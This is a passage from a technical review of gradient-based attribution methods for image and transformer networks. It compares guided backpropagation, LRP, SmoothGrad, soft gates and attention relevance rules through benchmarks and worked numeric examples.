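| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
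| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

LRP did best when it used the z-plus rule in every hidden layer, the setting most exposed to rank-one collapse. Guided backpropagation beat the gradient and put most of its score on the right object, which a map that only copied all the picture's edges could not do. Grad-CAM, which passes the randomization test, came last, partly because the last convolutional layer has only 7×7 positions and most of the small objects are smaller than one position.

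The ranking of the methods depends on the test conditions. For large targets, the gradient had a higher mass accuracy than guided backpropagation, 0.82 against 0.76. Arras and colleagues also used the benchmark itself to choose the best variant of each method and the best of ten ways to combine the three colour channels, which a user without known answers can't do. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline but only 0.27 with a black one.

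Guided backpropagation and deconvnet were each tested with the modified rule at every ReLU and with it only at those in the convolutional layers. Guided backpropagation was about 0.10 better with the rule at every ReLU. Deconvnet was about 0.15 better with the rule only in the convolutional layers, and its accuracy was near zero with the rule at every ReLU.

Deconvnet fails because the network has no max-pooling. With deconvnet's rule at every ReLU, the map therefore depends only on the answer. Using the true gradient in the fully connected layers restores some information about the picture and the question, through the forward gates in those layers.

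Arras and colleagues conclude that the randomization test is too far removed from the actual prediction to judge explanations. They suspect that the collapse Sixt and colleagues found matters only in networks with very many layers, while their own network has 12. This reply is weak because Sixt and colleagues measured almost complete collapse of the z-plus rule in a CIFAR-10 network with only six layers.

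The two results are also compatible because CLEVR-XAI never compares the maps for two answers to the same question. It varies the question, which changes the activations in the forward pass. The z-plus rule divides relevance in proportion to those activations, so its map can move from the sphere to a cube when the question changes, even if the map doesn't depend on which answer the user selects. The maps for "metal" and "rubber" should both lie on the cyan sphere, so a method that gives the same map for both could get a perfect score.

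The epsilon rule should preserve more information about the selected answer, but using it in the last three layers gave LRP equal or slightly lower scores, which also fits this reading. CLEVR-XAI is therefore good evidence that guided backpropagation and z-plus maps can find the object that a question is about, but it doesn't establish whether they can explain why the network chose one answer over another.

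### What occlusion and retraining can miss

A method can also score high on occlusion when its maps are only weakly sensitive to class. Suppose an image has four patches that contribute 6, 4, 0 and 0 to the logit for "dog" and 4, 5, 0 and 0 to the logit for "cat". The network predicts "dog", with a logit of 10 against 9. A method that marks the first two patches equally for both classes does very well on occlusion, because covering them reduces either logit to zero. But its map doesn't show that "dog" wins because of the first patch, while the second contributes 1 more to "cat" than to "dog".

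Zheng and colleagues explain the good occlusion scores of guided backpropagation and LRP in a similar way. In their account, a high-scoring pixel feeds many active units, so removing it disturbs the decision. Removing it would also disturb other logits.

Occlusion also has a technical weakness. The output may fall because a partly covered image is unlike the images the network was trained on. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this and add that different ways of covering a region give different results. They still consider occlusion closer to practice, since it tests the trained network that people will use.

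In 2019, Hooker and colleagues published ROAR (remove and retrain), a test intended to avoid evaluating a network on altered images when it was trained only on unaltered ones. As Arras and colleagues describe it, the test replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every image with the average colour and trains a new network on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate than one trained after random removal, the map had found important pixels.

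ROAR doesn't separate the true derivative from the modified rules. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did about as well as random removal or worse. Kim and colleagues had also found only small differences in their retraining experiments on CIFAR-10 when they removed the highest-scoring pixels first.

ROAR measures whether the remaining data are enough to learn the task, not what the original network used, so an accurate map can score badly. For example, a network might recognise boats by their hulls alone, although their sails would do as well. An accurate map marks the hull, but when the hull is removed, the retrained network learns to use the sails and keeps its accuracy. The map then looks no better than a random one. The removed pixels can also reveal the class. If a map traces the outline of a boat, replacing those pixels with a flat colour leaves a boat-shaped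 outline.

In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks still produce incompatible results about which method is most faithful. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, asking which of two maps is correct usually makes sense only after stating the assumptions behind each. For the modified rules, this means first deciding what their maps measure.

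### Maps as input information

Zheng and colleagues, who grouped these methods under the negative filtering rule, propose that the maps show the input information the network uses, not how important each pixel is.

On this account, the maps survive randomization because random weights still align the backward signal with the activations. A change that destroys the alignment should therefore destroy the maps too. Zheng and colleagues tested this by setting most weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomizing them. They kept 0.25% of the inputs in the linear layer and only the first row and column of each convolution filter. The maps lost much of the content they had kept under randomization.

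They present this as evidence against the rank-one explanation, which in their view predicts that no change to the top layers can affect the map. This conclusion is too strong, because extreme removal can break the conditions of Sixt and colleagues' theorem, and in convolutional layers the amount of relevance at each position can still vary after the channels have collapsed. In VGG-16's first fully connected layer, keeping 0.25% of the 25,088 inputs would leave about 63, so the backward signal would reach only a few channels at any position, which alone could make parts of the map disappear.

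The removal experiment shows that the upper layers can affect these maps. The result is little help to a user who wants to compare two classes, because choosing another class doesn't cut most of the connections.

In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested the claim that large activations keep the maps from changing. For each layer of a trained VGG-16, they started the backward pass from only the largest 10% of activations, then from only the smallest 10% of positive activations. They did this with guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z-plus rule. The two maps clearly differed when the pass started in a low layer. The difference shrank to nothing as the starting layer moved up, and both maps approached the ordinary one.

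This is strong evidence against Binder and colleagues' explanation as applied to the upper layers. If the map stayed similar because the strongest units there still dominate the output, leaving those units out should change it. Large activations in lower layers could still play a role, since every path to the input passes through them. The experiment also weakens the defence that the similarity is justified, because a map that looks the same whether the backward pass starts from a layer's strongest or weakest units contains hardly any information about which units mattered.

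If a map shows the information that the network used, the map should contain enough of it to reproduce the decision. Zheng and colleagues test this by rescaling a guided backpropagation map to the image's range of pixel values and feeding it to the network as if it were an image. They compare the contributions that the last layer's inputs make to the chosen logit, cᵢ for the original image and cᵢ* for the map:

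KIS = 1 − Σ|cᵢ* − cᵢ| / Σ|cᵢ|

KIS (key information sufficiency) is 1 if the map produces exactly the same contributions as the image. If the contributions change from (4, −1, 2) to (3, 0, 1), KIS is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. It is negative if the absolute changes add up to more than the absolute values of the original contributions.

On a CIFAR-10 network with 92.47% accuracy, the values formed two clusters, one above zero and one below. The network made more errors on images in the lower cluster. If this holds for other networks, it could help flag unreliable predictions. But a rescaled map is an unusual input, so a low value may mean only that the network can't handle such images. Zheng and colleagues raise the same objection to tests that mask pixels.

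They also applied the measure to networks with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network give the attacker's chosen label. The maps highlighted the trigger for all four attacks they tried. The map alone was enough to reproduce the decision for BadNet and Dynamic, but not for InputAware and WaNet, because their triggers work only together with the rest of the image. WaNet, for instance, slightly warps the whole image, so its effect depends on the image's content.

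## High-frequency noise and softened backward gates, 2017–2026

Guided backpropagation and the z-plus rule avoid the grain of gradient maps but lose most of the class information. Other researchers have looked for the source of the grain to remove it more selectively. Whether removing it improves the map depends on whether the grain is evidence about the network.

### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how the gradient varies from one input to the next in networks with random weights. Their test networks had one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and the gradient at one input gave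 almost no information about the gradient at the next.

The explanation uses the sum over paths. A path contributes to the gradient only if every ReLU along it is active. With random weights, different paths make uncorrelated contributions, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the paths that are active at both. Suppose that each input activates half of the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are active for both inputs. Then only half of the units that are active for the first input are also active for the second, and the share of common paths halves with each layer:

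correlation = (1/2)ᴸ

L is the number of layers. After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001.

Shortcut connections slow the decline in correlation between gradients at different inputs, because a path can also go around a layer. In a simplified residual network, each layer multiplies the gradient's variance by 1 + 1 = 2 and the covariance between gradients at two inputs by 1 + 1/2, so the correlation after L layers is (3/4)ᴸ, or about 0.06 after ten layers. Combining shortcuts with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's input to a standard mean and variance, slows the decline much further, to roughly 1/√L.

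Shattering helps explain why a gradient map can change so much between similar images. It explains less directly the grain in a single map, because grain is variation between neighbouring pixels, not between inputs. The formulas also assume random weights and fully connected layers, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. The assumption that only a quarter of the units are active for both inputs describes typical pairs of examples. Two images that look identical share most of their active units, so their gradients should be more alike than the formulas imply.

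### Noise from pooling and stride

In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues split each attribution map into spatial frequencies, from broad patches of light and dark to rapid pixel-to-pixel changes, and averaged the results over 1,000 images. Gradient-based maps had more power at high frequencies than maps from methods that only alter the image and observe the output. The extra high-frequency power came mainly from downsampling layers, which shrink the grid of activations.

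Max-pooling can turn an even backward signal into a scattered one. Suppose a row of four pixels is split into two windows of two, and each window receives a backward signal of 1. If the first and fourth pixels held the largest values in their windows, the four pixels receive 1, 0, 0 and 1, whereas average pooling would have sent 0.5 to each. Every further max-pooling layer scatters the signal again.

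A convolution with a stride of 2, which moves two pixels at a time, has a similar effect. In one dimension, a filter with three weights covers every other pixel only with its middle weight. Each pixel in between is covered twice, by the last weight of one window and the first weight of the next. If all weights and all backward signals are 1, the pixels receive 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. In an image, a 3×3 filter with the same stride covers some pixels with one weight, others with two and others with four, which produces a checkerboard pattern.

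Muzellec and colleagues traced the signal through ResNet50V2, a variant of ResNet-50 with max-pooling between its blocks. High-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained network showed a similar pattern, but a version with average pooling clearly differed. VGG-16 gave similar results.

The result for the untrained network is strong evidence that part of the grain comes from the architecture rather than from training. The grain can still be accurate, because in a network with max-pooling, a small change to a pixel has no effect through a window in which that pixel isn't the largest value.

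### Filtering the finished map

As a remedy, Muzellec and colleagues propose FORGrad, which removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the map. The right cut-off depends on the network and the attribution method, so they use training images to find the value for each combination that maximises a score based on two tests. One test inserts the highest-scoring pixels into a blank image and measures how quickly the prediction recovers. The other deletes them from the original image and measures how quickly the prediction falls. They report that filtering improved every gradient-based method they tried and made these methods competitive with ones that need hundreds or thousands of forward passes.

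The filter is tuned on the same score used to measure the improvement, which gives it an advantage. The comparison with slower methods also favours smooth maps. Occlusion gives every pixel in a covered region the same value, so its maps have little high-frequency power regardless of the network.

Muzellec and colleagues also checked whether filtering destroys information. They altered an image slightly and predicted the new output, first with the original gradient and then with filtered ones. The filtered gradients predicted it nearly as well as the original, and much better than a gradient of zeros, a shuffled gradient or random noise. The low frequencies therefore contain much of the gradient's useful information, at least for the changes they tried.

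For other changes, a smoothed map can miss the whole effect on the score. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have derivatives of 5, −4, 5 and −4. Raising all four by 1 raises a linear score by 2, which a smoothed map with 0.5 at each pixel predicts correctly. Raising only the first pixel by 1 raises the score by 5, but the smoothed map predicts 0.5. Adding a fine stripe of +1, −1, +1, −1 raises the score by 18, but the smoothed map predicts no change. The filter would therefore remove the evidence if a network recognises a fabric by its fine stripes, though the smoothed map may be more useful for a question about an ear or a wheel.

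Filtering also can't restore missing class information. The filter is linear, so if guided backpropagation gives two classes proportional maps, the filtered maps are proportional too.

In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) try to remove the checkerboard where it arises. They compute maps in a network's hidden layers, and their first method changes the backward pass of each downsampling convolution so that every position receives a signal through every weight. In the row with three weights of 1, each pixel would then receive 3 instead of alternating between 1 and 2. This is another modified backward rule, and it removes a real difference between pixels, because a pixel under two windows influences the output through both.

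Their second method replaces each downsampling convolution with layers trained to match its output. These layers shrink the grid by interpolation, with an ordinary convolution before and after. Herdt and colleagues report smoother maps from these methods. The second method uses the true derivatives of the new layers, not those of the original convolution. Matching outputs doesn't guarantee matching derivatives, as the loan example of Anders and colleagues showed, so the new map could differ from the old one in more than its noise.

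### SmoothGrad and its cost

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, explain what SmoothGrad estimates when it averages the gradients of noisy copies of an input. Let ε be Gaussian noise and S̄(x) the average of the logit over all noisy versions of x. Then

S̄(x) = E[S(x + ε)]

∇S̄(x) = E[∇S(x + ε)] ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ ∇S(x + εᵢ)

The sum on the right is SmoothGrad with N noisy copies. It approaches the exact gradient of S̄, a smoothed version of the network, as N grows. With very little noise, S̄ is almost the original network and the grain returns. Adding noise makes the map smoother but also makes S̄ differ more from the network.

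Averaging over noise changes both the derivative and the output of a ReLU. At an input of 0.1, the derivative is 1 and the output is 0.1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the input is positive 54% of the time, so the average derivative is 0.54. The average output is 0.45.

The choice of noise level has no firm theoretical basis, and Zhou and colleagues describe current practice as heuristic. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, for example, uses a standard deviation of 10% of the pixel range and 50 copies. For the ReLU above, an average over 50 copies would typically differ from the true value by about 0.07. Halving this error takes four times as many copies, and each copy needs its own forward and backward pass.

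Averaging also assumes that noise changes the strength of the scores but not their position. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, object that in weather models the scores move. Noise can change which position in a max-pooling window has the largest value, and the backward signal then goes to the new position. Averaging the displaced maps blurs them. In one example, noise that altered a rain forecast by about 1% visibly altered its gradient map.

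Their alternative treats each map as a distribution of mass over the grid and looks for the distribution that can be moved to match all of them with the least movement. If one map has all its mass at position 2 and another at position 6, the ordinary average puts half at each, while this method puts the mass around position 4. This makes sense if a single storm front has shifted between the two maps. If the network responds to separate features at 2 and 6, the result highlights a place that neither map marked. The method also discards signs, because mass can't be negative. Essafouri and colleagues report better results than gradient-based baselines on a regional weather model.

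### The soft gate

A formula gives the averaged derivative of the ReLU directly, without sampling. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) uses this formula as a backward rule. The rule softens only the ReLU's gate in the backward pass, so the forward activations and logits stay the same.

Let z be the input to a ReLU, its pre-activation. Small changes to the image move it around, and the derivation assumes that it then follows a normal distribution with mean z and standard deviation s. The unit is active whenever the pre-activation Z is positive, which has the probability

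P(Z > 0) = P((Z − z)/s > −z/s) = Φ(z/s)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The rule multiplies the backward signal by this probability instead of by 1 or 0. In practice the user sets s, which Satkiewicz and colleagues call the temperature.

| Pre-activation z | Forward gate | Soft gate, s = 1 | Soft gate, s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
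| 0.1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Satkiewicz and colleagues argue that a hard gate can delete part of a coherent feature. If two units each respond to half of a pattern and one unit's pre-activation is just below zero, the gradient contains only the other unit's half, whereas the soft gate keeps some of both.

The soft gate also removes the sudden jump in the small network from the first section, where the gradient went from (5, −4) at the input (1, 0.99) to (0, 1) at (1, 1.01). With s = 0.6, the soft gate gives (2.26, −1.39) at the first input and (2.17, −1.32) at the second, both close to the average of the two original gradients.

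In a network with one hidden layer, the soft-gate map is the exact gradient of a smoothed network, and it equals SmoothGrad's limit if all the filters have the same length. This isn't true in general for deeper networks, because the product of the gates along a path equals the probability that the whole path is active only if the units switch independently. Units in real networks often switch together because they share inputs.

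Applying a ReLU twice shows the problem. ReLU(ReLU(x)) is the same function as ReLU(x), and noise around x = 0 opens both gates together half the time, so the expected derivative is 0.5 for both versions. The soft gate gives 0.5 for the single ReLU but 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 for the double one, so it lacks implementation invariance. This reduction matters because it differs between paths, depending on how strongly the units along each path are related.

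Max-pooling gets a soft version too. The backward signal is divided among the values in a window by a softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

For a window with values 1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0 and a temperature τ of 0.3, the shares of the signal are about 0.55, 0.39, 0.04 and 0.02, so a near tie no longer sends all of it to one pixel. If the values are 7, 3, 2 and 1, the pixel with value 7 still receives nearly all of it.

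### Results and the choice of temperature

Satkiewicz and colleagues tested three networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, VGG11 and PVT, a transformer for images. They used temperatures of 0.6 for ReLU and 0.3 for max-pooling throughout, and five main measures:

- Infidelity replaces patches of the image with noise and compares the change in the logit with the change the map predicts.
- Focus arranges several images in a mosaic and checks how much of the map's score falls on those of the target class.
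- Faithfulness Correlation compares the scores of patches with the effect of replacing them with grey.
- Monotonicity Correlation compares the scores of groups of pixels with how strongly the logit varies when random values replace them.
- Max Sensitivity is the largest relative change in the map under slight noise.

These are the average results for ResNet-50 on 1,000 images, or 1,000 mosaics for Focus.

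| Measure | Better if | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | lower | 83.3 | 66.9 | 6.0 |
| Focus | higher | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | higher | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Monotonicity Correlation | higher | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Max Sensitivity | lower | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.12 |

They also used the new rule inside other procedures, such as SmoothGrad. Across all networks, procedures and measures, it beat the gradient in 46 of 60 comparisons, lost in seven and gave an unclear result in seven. It is also fast. On ResNet-50, ten images took 0.097 seconds with the soft gate, 0.064 with the gradient and 2.632 with SmoothGrad.

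These are large improvements, and Infidelity is relevant to anyone who wants to know the effect of changing a region. But it is a hard test for the gradient, because a derivative describes tiny changes while the test replaces whole patches.

Lowering the ReLU temperature from 0.6 to 0.3 raised Infidelity on ResNet-50 from 6.0 to 25.5, while raising it to 1 made the maps steadier but lowered both correlation measures. Satkiewicz and colleagues chose the settings as a compromise after trying others on validation images. Using one temperature for every ReLU only roughly fits the derivation, in which s should depend on how much each unit's input varies.

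Softer gates can make a map more stable by making it depend less on the input, so stability alone does not make a map better. As the temperature rises, every ReLU gate approaches 1/2, whatever the input. In the small network, the map then becomes (0, 0.5) for every input. Deconvnet maps are also independent of the input in a network without pooling.

### The class and randomization tests

The soft gate keeps negative signals because it has no backward gate. This lets it separate the classes in the two-class network where guided backpropagation could not. For the input (1, 2) and s = 0.6, the maps are (1.95, 0.05) for class A and (4.86, −0.86) for class B, close to the gradients (2, 0) and (5, −1).

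In real networks the evidence is less clear. Satkiewicz and colleagues correlated the map for each image's true class with the map for a random class. On ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.03 for the gradient and 0.06 for the soft gate. Such low averages would suggest that the maps depend on the class, but positive and negative correlations can cancel. If half the images had a correlation of 0.4 and the other half −0.4, the average would be zero, even though the two maps would share a pattern in every image.

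On ResNet-50, softening the gate seems to reduce class sensitivity somewhat, though far less than guided backpropagation does, which gives nearly identical maps for different classes. The standard deviation of the correlations was 0.23 for the gradient and 0.42 for the soft gate, so a typical pair of soft-gate maps was nearly twice as strongly correlated, positively or negatively. The standard deviation also rose steadily with the ReLU temperature, from 0.26 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.45 at 1. On VGG11, the soft gate raised it only slightly, from 0.29 for the gradient to 0.33.

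A second procedure, PullbackAscent, gives better evidence that the signal contains class information. It moves the image a step in the direction of the soft-gate map, recomputes the map, and repeats, usually five times. The explanation is the difference between the final image and the original. With "ostrich" as the target and ten steps, necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs without any ostriches, which could not happen if the backward pass only redrew the input. The same procedure with the ordinary gradient usually produced noise.

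PullbackAscent did worse on the class test, with an average correlation of 0.21 on ResNet-50. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that maps for different classes can reuse the same structures in the image. This is plausible, since the same branch could become an ostrich's neck or a snake, but then part of the explanation would fit several classes.

They report no parameter randomization test, though the theory gives some reason to expect that a soft gate would pass one. In the random network that Nie and colleagues analysed, guided backpropagation recovered the image because it kept only positive output weights. With a soft gate, positive and negative output weights still cancel on average, as they do for the gradient. The proof of rank-one collapse doesn't apply either, because the matrices keep their negative entries. But these arguments don't show how much a trained network's map would change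 if only its last layers were randomized, and the stronger correlation between classes on ResNet-50 is a reason to run that test.

### Measuring what smoothing gives up

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, take a less favourable view of smoothing. They treat the plain gradient as the reference and regard a smoothed map as the gradient of a substitute network f̃. The explanation gap is the squared difference between the two gradients, added up over the data:

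G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

By this definition, the plain gradient has a gap of zero. For most methods, nobody can write down the substitute network, so the gap is estimated as the absolute difference between the expected frequency of the method's map and that of the gradient. Expected frequency is the power-weighted average of a map's spatial frequencies, and it is high for grainy maps.

They measured both on two convolutional networks trained on ImageNette, one with ReLUs and one with softplus.

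| Method | ReLU network: expected frequency | ReLU network: gap | Softplus network: expected frequency | Softplus network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |

On the ReLU network, the three methods with the smoothest maps also had the largest gaps. But the estimate makes this almost inevitable, since any method that lowers the expected frequency increases the gap by the same amount.

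The estimate can also miss serious errors. Flipping a map from left to right leaves its expected frequency unchanged, so a map that highlights the wrong side of the image can have a gap of zero. The zero for guided backpropagation on the softplus network needs similar caution, because that network has no ReLUs for the rule to modify and the map is probably just the gradient. On ResNet-50, guided backpropagation had a higher expected frequency than the gradient (0.294 against 0.263), so its clean appearance doesn't always mean less high-frequency power.

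Mehrpanah and colleagues didn't test the soft gate, but by their definition any map that differs from the gradient is less faithful, so the soft gate's map would be too. The Infidelity results of Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest the opposite because they measure the effect of replacing whole patches. Both can be right, as with the four pixels whose derivatives were 5, −4, 5 and −4. The grainy map is correct for a single pixel, and the smooth one predicts the effect of raising the whole group. A claim that smoothing makes a map more or less faithful therefore needs to specify the size and kind of input change.

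### Training smoother networks

The table also shows that training with softplus avoids the trade-off. It nearly halved the expected frequency of the plain gradient, from 0.390 to 0.202, and the map is still the true gradient of the network that makes the predictions. β-smoothing, by contrast, swaps in softplus after training and computes the map from the altered network. Mehrpanah and colleagues found the same trend on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, using ten training runs per dataset, with sharper activation functions giving grainier gradients.

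This experiment and the one on pooling show that the activation function and the pooling layer both contribute to the grain, since changing either one changes the amount. Mehrpanah and colleagues interpret the grain as a sign that the network relies on fine detail in the image. They support this with a theorem that abrupt changes in the network's output and high frequencies in its gradient map increase together when neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated, as they are in photographs. The untrained ResNet50V2 produces similar grain, which is a reason not to interpret all of it as learned reliance on detail.

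Softplus networks train more slowly. To compare them fairly, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training each network once it reached a set accuracy for its dataset, so the results don't establish how much accuracy a network trained as far as possible would lose by using softplus.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) keeps the ReLU and combines adversarial training with a small smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block. The smoothing block blurs each feature map with a Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps with a 1×1 convolution, and adds the result to the original maps. The gradient maps became more concentrated on a few pixels, as measured by the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all of the total. On CIFAR-10, the index rose from 0.49 to 0.68 with adversarial training and was 0.67 with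 the smoothing block added. On ImageNette, it rose only from 0.51 to 0.54.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% to 80.8%, but accuracy on images altered to fool the network rose from 4.8% to 53.9%. In a study with 65 participants, people rated the maps from the smoothed networks as more sufficient and trustworthy. Such ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness, but the map is the network's own gradient, so if it misleads, a modified backward rule isn't the cause. However, the method explains a newly trained network, so anyone explaining a network already in use still has to choose a rule for the backward pass.

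## Backward rules for transformers and other architectures, 2021–2026

Researchers designed deconvnet, guided backpropagation and the early relevance rules for networks made mainly of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. Transformers also contain attention, softmax, layer normalization and smooth activation functions. The older rules don't specify how to handle these operations, so researchers have to extend a rule before using it on a transformer, and there is usually more than one way to do so.

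### Guided backpropagation without ReLU modules

Many transformers use GELU where older networks used ReLU:

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

Φ is the normal distribution function that also defines the soft gate. GELU is close to ReLU for inputs far from zero, but it is smooth and slightly negative for negative inputs.

Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, implements guided backpropagation by searching the network for modules of type torch.nn.ReLU. To each one it attaches a hook, a small function that sets negative backward signals to zero. A GELU module gets no hook because it has a different type, and neither does a ReLU called as a function instead of created as a module. The documentation has a warning about ReLU functions but doesn't mention GELU.

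If the search finds no ReLU module, the code raises no error and returns the ordinary gradient as the guided backpropagation map. It still prints a warning that it is setting hooks on ReLU activations, because the warning is printed before the search.

This can mislead someone who is testing the method. In the earlier two-class network, guided backpropagation can't distinguish the classes. If the programmer had called the ReLUs as functions, Captum would return the gradient maps, which differ between the classes, and guided backpropagation would seem to distinguish them. In a network that mixes ReLU modules and functions, the backward gate would apply only to the modules.

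The rule is ambiguous for GELU, so adding GELU to the search wouldn't be enough. Captum multiplies the signal by the layer's true slope and then removes negative results. For a ReLU, removing negative signals before the multiplication gives the same map. But GELU has a slope of about −0.08 at z = −1. Captum's order would therefore turn a signal of −2 into about 0.17 and keep it, whereas removing negative signals first would block it. Deconvnet also relies on max-pooling to tie its map to the image, and a standard vision transformer has none.

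### Why normalization and products need rules

Relevance rules have a different problem in transformers. In a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input sums to the logit, but layer normalization and products of two signals both break this equality.

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are vectors that represent word pieces or, in a vision transformer, square image patches. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the numbers leaves the result unchanged. The sum of gradient times input is therefore zero for layer normalization, because it measures how the output responds when all inputs grow in proportion.

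A token with the numbers (5, 2, −1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.45, so its first normalized number is 3/2.45 = 1.22. For this output, gradient times input gives the three inputs scores of 0.34, −0.27 and −0.07, which add up to 0. If the backward pass treats the standard deviation as a constant, the scores are 1.36, −0.27 and 0.14, which add up to 1.22.

Products have the opposite problem. For the output x₁x₂ at (2, 3), gradient times input gives 6 to each factor, for a total of 12 instead of 6. A rule can bring the total back to 6 by treating x₂ as a constant, which gives (6, 0), treating x₁ as a constant, which gives (0, 6), or halving both scores, which gives (3, 3). Such products occur in attention and in gated units, which multiply two signals computed from the same input.

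An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token with linear layers. For a given token, it multiplies its query with every key to get a score z for each token, and softmax turns these scores into positive weights p that add up to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

o = Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ

The weights depend on the tokens too, so this is a product of two signals, and each score is another.

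### Two sets of rules for attention

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derived an equation for the relevance that gradient times input gains or loses in an attention head, one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel. This error can make some heads count for too much in the map and others for too little. To correct it, they treat the attention weights as constants in the backward pass, so relevance reaches the tokens only through the values. They also treat the standard deviation in layer normalization as a constant. They report that these rules work better than gradient times input in experiments.

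Achtibat and colleagues proposed AttnLRP in 2024, which also sends relevance through the attention weights. It gives half of the output's relevance to the values and half to the weights. The softmax rule then passes the weights' share to the scores:

R(zⱼ) = zⱼ · (R(pⱼ) − pⱼ · Σₖ R(pₖ))

Each attention score passes half of its relevance to the query and half to the key. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) contrasts this with CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights constant. No relevance then reaches the softmax, so CP-LRP needs no rule for it.

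*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that AttnLRP's softmax rule is exactly gradient times input. A programmer can therefore compute AttnLRP with ordinary gradient code by changing the derivatives of products, normalization layers and activation functions, and leaving softmax and the linear layers unchanged.

A small attention layer shows how the rules differ. Suppose one query gives two tokens scores of 1.10 and 0, so their attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The tokens' values are 4 and 2, so the output is 3.5, all of which counts as relevance.

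| Rule | Value of token 1 | Value of token 2 | Query and keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 4.32 |
| Weights held constant | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 1.96 |

Holding the attention weights constant conserves relevance. AttnLRP also conserves it when splitting a product equally between the attention weights and the values, but its softmax rule then loses most of the weights' half. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) measured a similar loss in a trained network, where the AttnLRP softmax rule retained 29% of the relevance and constant weights retained 82%. AttnLRP still located objects better on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer.

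Holding the attention weights constant leaves out part of a word's influence, even though the scores still add up to the output. A word may matter mainly because it directs attention to another word, and with constant weights it gets no credit for doing so. AttnLRP gives it some credit, but the scores then no longer add up to the output.

Both sets of rules clearly improve on gradient times input in some respect. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked attribution methods on 1,000 photographs. On ViT-B, AttnLRP's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box around the object in 83% of cases, compared with 64% for gradient times input and about 61% for a random pixel. Slight noise also changed AttnLRP's maps much less than those of gradient times input, with a Max Sensitivity of 0.93 against 3.29.

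HiLRP passes relevance through GELU unchanged, as the basic LRP rule does at a ReLU. In gradient terms, this multiplies the backward signal by GELU(z)/z, which equals Φ(z). This is the soft gate with s = 1, derived from conservation instead of smoothing. At z = 1, the factor is 0.84, while GELU's true slope is 1.08.

### Relevance patching in language models

Researchers can test attribution scores for language models by intervening inside the network. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy one internal activation from the first run into the second, and measure the change in the output. This requires a separate forward pass for every activation. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each activation's change by its gradient.

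*RelP* (2025) introduces relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in this estimate with a coefficient from LRP rules. The experiments used 100 prompts in which the model has to work out who receives something, as in "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to". They covered eight models: three sizes of GPT-2, two Pythia models, two Qwen2 models and Gemma2-2B. Relevance patching correlated better with activation patching than the gradient-based estimate did, especially for the outputs of the MLP layers (the fully connected layers between attention layers) and for the residual stream (the running sum to which every layer adds its output).

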